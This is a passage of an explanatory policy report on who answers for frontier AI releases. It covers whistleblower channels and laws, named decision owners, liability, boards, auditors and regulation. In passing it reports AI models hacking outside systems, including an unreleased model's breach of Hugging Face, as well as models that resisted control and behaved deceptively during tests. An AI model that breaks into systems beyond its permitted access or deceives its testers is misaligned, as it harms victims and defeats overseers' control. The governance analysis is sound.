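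Employees can also speak out together without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies, or more than 1,300 by Nolan's count, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Signing a letter is easier and less risky than resigning. But some people that senior help decide what their own companies build, so they can do more than ask a government to act.

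### The November 2026 warnings

The dispute moved closer to actual releases in November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that had been hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

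Two dozen sources cannot show how common these views are, only that some people had stopped relying on the release process to lead to the right answer by itself. Any reviewers among them have the same strict duties as the safety-group member, and telling a reporter anonymously does not replace telling the person who decides, though they may have done both.

The staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal deployment only. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but an unreleased model carried out the Hugging Face breach. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Amodei's pause on new releases came within a week. Nothing public shows that the employees' worries caused it, but the pause shows that a worried reviewer there was asking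 for something the company could do.

### Channels and legal protection

Reviewers are more likely to object if they know where to send an objection and don't expect to lose their jobs for it. In July 2026, Anthropic listed three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The anonymous channel offers the most protection but has the narrowest scope, so a reviewer who thinks a launch is reckless, even though it breaks no written commitment, would have to use one of the others.

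Under the 2025 version of the policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also one of the two people who approve releases. Anthropic therefore promised a way to take reports about the officer's conduct to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising a company, in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

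OpenAI has a worse history on this point. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After Vox reported this, Altman apologised and the company dropped the clauses. That October, OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy, which offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may go to regulators. Google DeepMind's staff can use Google's general channels for reporting misconduct.

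California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform officers and directors about reports every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

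The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The testers and the safety-group member would qualify, but the photo-search engineer would not, and a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not either. A catastrophic risk has to reach a threshold of harm like the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and an attack on one hospital might not reach it. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight, so the hospital attack, which a gang directed, would probably not qualify. The reviewer would have a stronger case if the company had promised in its published framework to test its safeguards, because she could then report a broken promise without having to prove a catastrophic risk.

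The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People may report directly to the authorities without reporting internally first, and the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. But the directive protects reports about breaches of law, and a company can take reckless risks without breaking the law. National courts in Europe may also be of little help if an American company dismisses a reviewer in San Francisco.

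The two laws differ most on disclosures to the press. The European directive protects people who go public if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities have failed to act in time. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, so it would not cover an employee in California who took her fears to Axios rather than to the attorney general.

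## Ways of making someone answer for a release

Whistleblower laws help employees get a warning out of a company, but they don't settle who must answer if an executive reads the warning and launches anyway. OpenAI published a good deal about the Hugging Face breach without naming anyone who made the decisions that led to it. To make someone answer next time, a company or a government can name a responsible person in advance, make the company pay for the harm, or give someone outside the chain of command the power to check the decision.

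### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

A decision owner is a named person with authority over a decision who must answer for it afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues published the most detailed plan for giving AI companies decision owners, *Who Can Say No?*, in October 2026. They want every AI company to state publicly who inside the company can stop a model, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI systems build new systems faster than people can check them.

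Rosenbacke and colleagues set a strict standard for an answer. It must name a person, because nobody can question a committee or a job title about a decision. It must also give the date the arrangement took effect and a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions were challenged. Somebody must have used the power to stop, or tested it in front of independent observers, and a company that has done neither must admit it. Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about how many decisions change after a challenge than about how often a company stops something, because frequent stops could mean either vigilance or weak earlier checks.

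The company would write a record of each important decision before acting on it. The record would list who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record, but the public would see only a summary without the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object with less fear of retaliation. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, because a release is often the last of hundreds of decisions.

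In the invented hospital case, the executive might have had to write on a form how many times anyone had tried to break the filter. The number was zero, and she probably would not have signed a form that showed this. But this depends on the form requiring that particular number. If it had required the number of trials the model had been through, she would have written sixty, which looks reassuring.

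Anthropic already meets much of this standard. Its policy gives the decision to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the current version is dated, and the pause in November showed that the company can stop. It seems to lack a number. OpenAI also used its power to stop when it slowed Astra in August, but it identifies the decision-maker only as "the chief executive or a designated person" and had not said who made that decision. OpenAI does write part of such a record. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a documented reason why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reason would no longer hold.

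The proposal's best feature is that a company could publish all this on its own, without slowing down or revealing anything about its models, so the usual excuse about rivals doesn't apply. But there is little direct evidence that it would work. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older arrangements, from the Roman veto to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, but they offer these as illustrations, not proof. Three of the researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way.

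### What happened when Britain named its bankers

Britain has required something similar of its banks since March 2016. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The regulator had fined only one executive of HBOS, a large bank that had needed a rescue.

Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators must approve the people who hold a bank's most senior jobs. Each of them has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together, so that someone is responsible for every important task. Regulators can fine or ban a manager if the bank breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such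 steps, but it dropped this before the regime began, so regulators must prove that a manager did not take them. This is fairer to managers, but the bank holds most of the evidence.

The case most like an AI release concerns TSB, a bank that moved about five million customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed at launch, leaving many customers unable to use their accounts. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a supplier's written confirmation that it was ready, but the confirmation rested partly on subcontractors' statements about work they still expected to finish. In 2023, a regulator fined him £81,620 for not getting better assurance. The executive in the hospital case made much the same mistake when she treated the condition about the filter as met. To defend herself under a regime like Britain's, she would have had to show that it was reasonable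 to rely on the safety group's recommendation to release without asking whether the filter worked.

Evidence about the regime's wider effects is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it was improving individual behaviour, but they were giving this answer to their own regulator. A year earlier, the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had found that many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Fines on senior managers have been rare, which might mean that managers now behave better or that cases are too hard to prove. It is hard to tell which, because every large bank came under the regime at the same time, leaving no comparable group without it. In 2025, the government proposed to halve the regime's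 administrative burden, so it evidently thought that some of the paperwork was not worth the cost.

AI companies could adopt the map of responsibilities now, but they could not create for themselves a regulator that approves managers before they start and can remove them from the industry. No authority has to approve the person who decides on releases at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Scapegoats, defensive decisions and names without power

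The named owner of a release may have too little power over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An AI company would create one if it named its head of testing as the owner of a release that only the chief executive could refuse. One test is whether the owner could have refused the release and kept her job. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add that the owner's explanation has to be able to lead to something, such as a correction or a penalty.

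Even a powerful owner can become a scapegoat. Abarca was the only individual regulators fined over TSB's failure, although the board had also approved the move. If the hospital company had dismissed its executive and changed nothing else, the next model might well have been released with another untested filter. The record should therefore name the people who supplied and challenged the evidence, and any review should also examine who designed the process.

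Naming one owner also doesn't require giving her all the power. In an elected dictatorship someone is always responsible, but nobody can stop the person in charge from making a bad decision. A company can name an owner who answers for the whole decision and still give a second officer a veto, and that officer then answers for not using it.

The most serious worry is that people who expect blame will make whichever decision is easiest to defend. New York began publishing the death rates of individual heart surgeons' patients in the early 1990s. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that such reports had led surgeons and hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania to avoid some of the sickest patients, whose health then suffered. An executive who answers for every disaster, but never for withholding a useful model, has a similar reason to refuse a release.

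Some of this caution is welcome for dangerous models, but delay can also lead to deaths. A model that is good at breaking into hospital systems may be just as good at finding the flaws hospitals need to repair, and an owner who thinks only of her own record might keep it from people who would use it to find them. To reduce this problem, Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the process rather than the result, as Lerner and Tetlock would. They would ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered each warning in writing. If she did, this documentation would protect her even if the release went badly.

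An owner who must answer every written warning has a reason to discourage people from writing them, and staff might learn to raise doubts in conversation instead. Counting challenges helps reveal this problem. If a company reports none to any of its last twenty releases, it is more likely that staff were afraid to object than that every release was safe.

### Making the company pay

If the hospital patients' families could recover their losses from the company, the company would have a reason to test the next filter even if no one could identify a guilty employee. Unlike naming an executive, liability also helps the victims.

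American negligence law already provides one way to make a company answer for a release. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that courts ask what precautions were reasonable, not just which ones were common. In a 1932 case, a court found a breach of duty because a tugboat lacked a working radio. Many other tugboats lacked one too, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, the AI company could not excuse its untested filter by showing that its rivals didn't test theirs either. Voluntary safety standards can also count as evidence of what was reasonable, so a company's promise to follow one may have some legal force even where no statute requires it.

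The company would argue that the gang caused the deaths. Kierans and colleagues answer with the example of nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise remain responsible when people misuse their systems. This seems right for the hospital case, because the filter was supposed to prevent that misuse. It is harder to accept when no reasonable test would have revealed the misuse.

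Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. If the release would earn it $20 billion, launching is profitable for the company even though the expected damage is five times what it would earn. The legal scholar John Coffee described this limit in 1981 and called it the deterrence trap.

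Insurance would not be enough. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The United States faced the same difficulty with nuclear accidents, and in 1957 it capped operators' liability at the most that insurance could provide. Victims can then expect quick payment up to the cap, but Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the damage itself. For risks of this size, somebody has to be able to stop a release before it happens.

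### Who bears the cost of a fine

A fine also tends to fall on the wrong people. Suppose a company pays $1 billion for a reckless release, and its shareholders bear the loss in proportion to their shares. An executive who approved the release and owns 0.01% of the company loses $100,000. A pension fund that owns 5% loses $50 million, although its savers had never heard of the model. When regulators fined TSB £48.65 million over its computer failure, the bank paid almost 600 times as much as Abarca did.

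Collins argues that members should share the cost of an organisation's wrong in proportion to how far they were implicated. Members can be implicated by enacting the wrong, endorsing it, or failing to act when they should have. In the hospital case, the executive would owe the most, the safety group somewhat less, and the board committee something for staying silent. The photo-search engineer was not implicated, but she might still owe a small amount if she benefited from the release or is well placed to help repair the damage. Collins counts shareholders as members of a company, so they can also owe part of the cost if they profited.

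On her view, then, a fine that reaches shareholders isn't simply unfair, because people who gain when a company launches early have a weaker complaint when they lose because it launched too early. She would object to dividing the cost by how many shares people own while ignoring what they did. That objection is especially strong at Anthropic, where public shareholders who lost money over a reckless release would have too few votes to replace the directors. A large fine would still hurt the founders and many of the staff, because they own stock.

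A company can get closer to Collins's distribution by holding back part of its executives' pay for several years and keeping it if a release they approved turns out to have been reckless. British rules already require banks to be able to recover senior managers' bonuses for at least seven years. They also forbid firms to pay fines that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on their executives, since that would shift the cost back to shareholders. Delayed pay suits AI companies because so much of their executives' pay is in stock. But it also gives executives another reason to hide bad news until the period ends.

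### Regulating the company instead of the model

Besides fining a company after harm occurs, a government can impose duties on it beforehand. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such rules should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI, for instance more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Most earlier proposals applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Such a threshold can quickly go out of date. In 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding.

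Their more important argument is that many dangers aren't specific to any one model. A company may fail to protect a secret method from thieves, hire a saboteur, quietly abolish an internal safety check, or use a model internally without ever releasing it. The Hugging Face breach, a year after they wrote, was a danger of this kind, because OpenAI's monitoring and test environment mattered at least as much as the model's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs are different because a manufacturer is unlikely to make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

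They also warn that if the law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, companies would have a reason not to look for such abilities. Rules based on spending avoid this problem, because a company can't escape them by staying ignorant.

This approach fits the collectivist view that some duties, such as ten years of competent testing, belong to the company. An individualist can accept it too, as a convenient way to reach the people in charge. But a small firm might build something dangerous for much less than $1 billion, and regulating the company doesn't by itself determine who in it must answer. British banking law regulates the bank and also makes named managers answerable.

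### Auditors, outside reviewers and boards

An internal auditor is an employee who checks whether the company's procedures work and reports to the board rather than to the managers who run them. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in 2023 that the leading AI companies needed such auditors because their boards otherwise depend on executives for information about the executives' own work. An auditor usually can't stop a launch, but she can examine the procedure when no launch is pending, without time pressure. In the hospital case, she would have had a good chance of noticing that nobody had the job of attacking the filter, which everyone involved in the release had missed.

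Outside reviewers are less dependent on the company, but currently none of them, including Anthropic's embedded evaluators, can stop anything either. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making them supervisors paid from a shared fund, so that no company pays its own checkers. A supervisor would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the end, the supervisor could block a few specific actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents work outside a closed environment.

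No company would want to be the only one with such a supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the supervisor's power to stop releases should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed up, as some treaties do. They also want each company to publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking times keep growing while build times shrink, the reviewers are probably falling behind, even if each report looks thorough.

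Their own examples show how such supervision fails. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and the auditor signed its misleading accounts. American regulators let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The Swiss regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Independence from the company would have helped in the first two cases, but the Swiss regulator already had it and still needed the will to act.

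A board has the most power of any internal check, because it can refuse a release and dismiss the person who proposed it. But it has to learn about the release in time, which OpenAI's framework does not guarantee. Directors have some legal reason to ask, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor a company's most important risks. In 2019, the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

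These cases give boards a reason to set up committees and reports, but the standard is low. The hospital company's board had a committee that received a summary, so a suit against its directors would probably fail unless the summary contained a clear warning. The directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to the patients.

| Who checks | Power to stop a release | What they could have done in the hospital case |
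|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | None, but can take a finding to the board | Notice that nobody had the job of attacking the filter |
| Outside reviewer | None at present | Try to break the filter and report the result |
| Supervisor, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose | Can block releases above a set level of ability | Hold the launch until somebody had attacked the filter |
| Board | Can refuse any release it hears about in time | Ask whether the filter worked, and refuse until it had an answer |

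### What the law requires

The strictest rule about who is responsible inside an AI company is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires companies to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organisation. Somebody must oversee how the company manages these risks, and suitable executives, including those who run research and product development, must be responsible for them. Another executive, who doesn't run those activities, must support and monitor the work, and somebody must provide independent assurance, for example through internal audit. The company must give these people enough money, staff and authority.

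OpenAI's public framework gives the oversight role to the directors of its Irish company. These directors oversee the risks of models that other people build and approve in California. The framework does not say who fills the other roles. It lists seven people or groups who may propose changes to it, from the general counsel to the head of Preparedness, but names no owner for any of the risks. The public version is a summary, so the company may have given the EU's AI Office more detail, but outsiders can't use the summary to find the person they should question.

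California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act also gives New York a specialised regulator by granting its financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law on the same subjects.

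| Law | In force | Maximum penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York originally planned penalties ten times as high. New York and California both define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is a step towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating the company. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million in California. If a month's delay would cost that company $100 million, it would save money by breaking the Californian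 rule even if it were certain to be caught. The American laws therefore rely mainly on publicity, the threat of penalties for repeated violations, and published promises being easier to enforce than private ones.

None of these three laws requires a company to publish the name of the person who approved a release, and their penalties apply to the company. The EU's code comes closest to Britain's regime for banks, because it directs companies to make particular executives responsible for the risks, but it gives nobody the power to approve or ban those executives.

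Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that SB 53 also did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. One likely reason is that the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe, and excludes some deceptive behaviour during tests. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and let the state sue for damages if they did not. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

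### The European inquiries and the San Francisco lawsuit

The European Commission is closer than any American authority to penalising an AI company for how it manages risk. In October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their models' break-ins that summer. It asked, among other things, whether any of the victims were in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or made a finding against either company.

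The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers doubted in October that the act covered the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a company would answer to the Commission for releasing a model carelessly but not for testing one carelessly, even though the tests caused the damage in 2026. The companies would then answer mainly to whoever they had harmed.

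On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their complaint relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders, such as Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". But it names only companies and one foundation as defendants, so the leaders don't have to defend themselves in court.

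An order to stop would act directly on the next release, so it would avoid the problem of fines falling on shareholders who decided nothing. It would also be an extraordinary order for one state judge to impose on an industry. The plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which is difficult for groups whose main complaint is a danger to everyone. They must also persuade the judge that the practices they object to are already unlawful or unfair. These include developing AI that improves itself, which no statute plainly forbids. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled the day after the filing.

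The suit could make individuals answer for a release even if it doesn't stop any model. If the case survives the companies' first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Someone at each company might then have to say who approved a particular release, what that person had read beforehand, and who had told them not to approve it.
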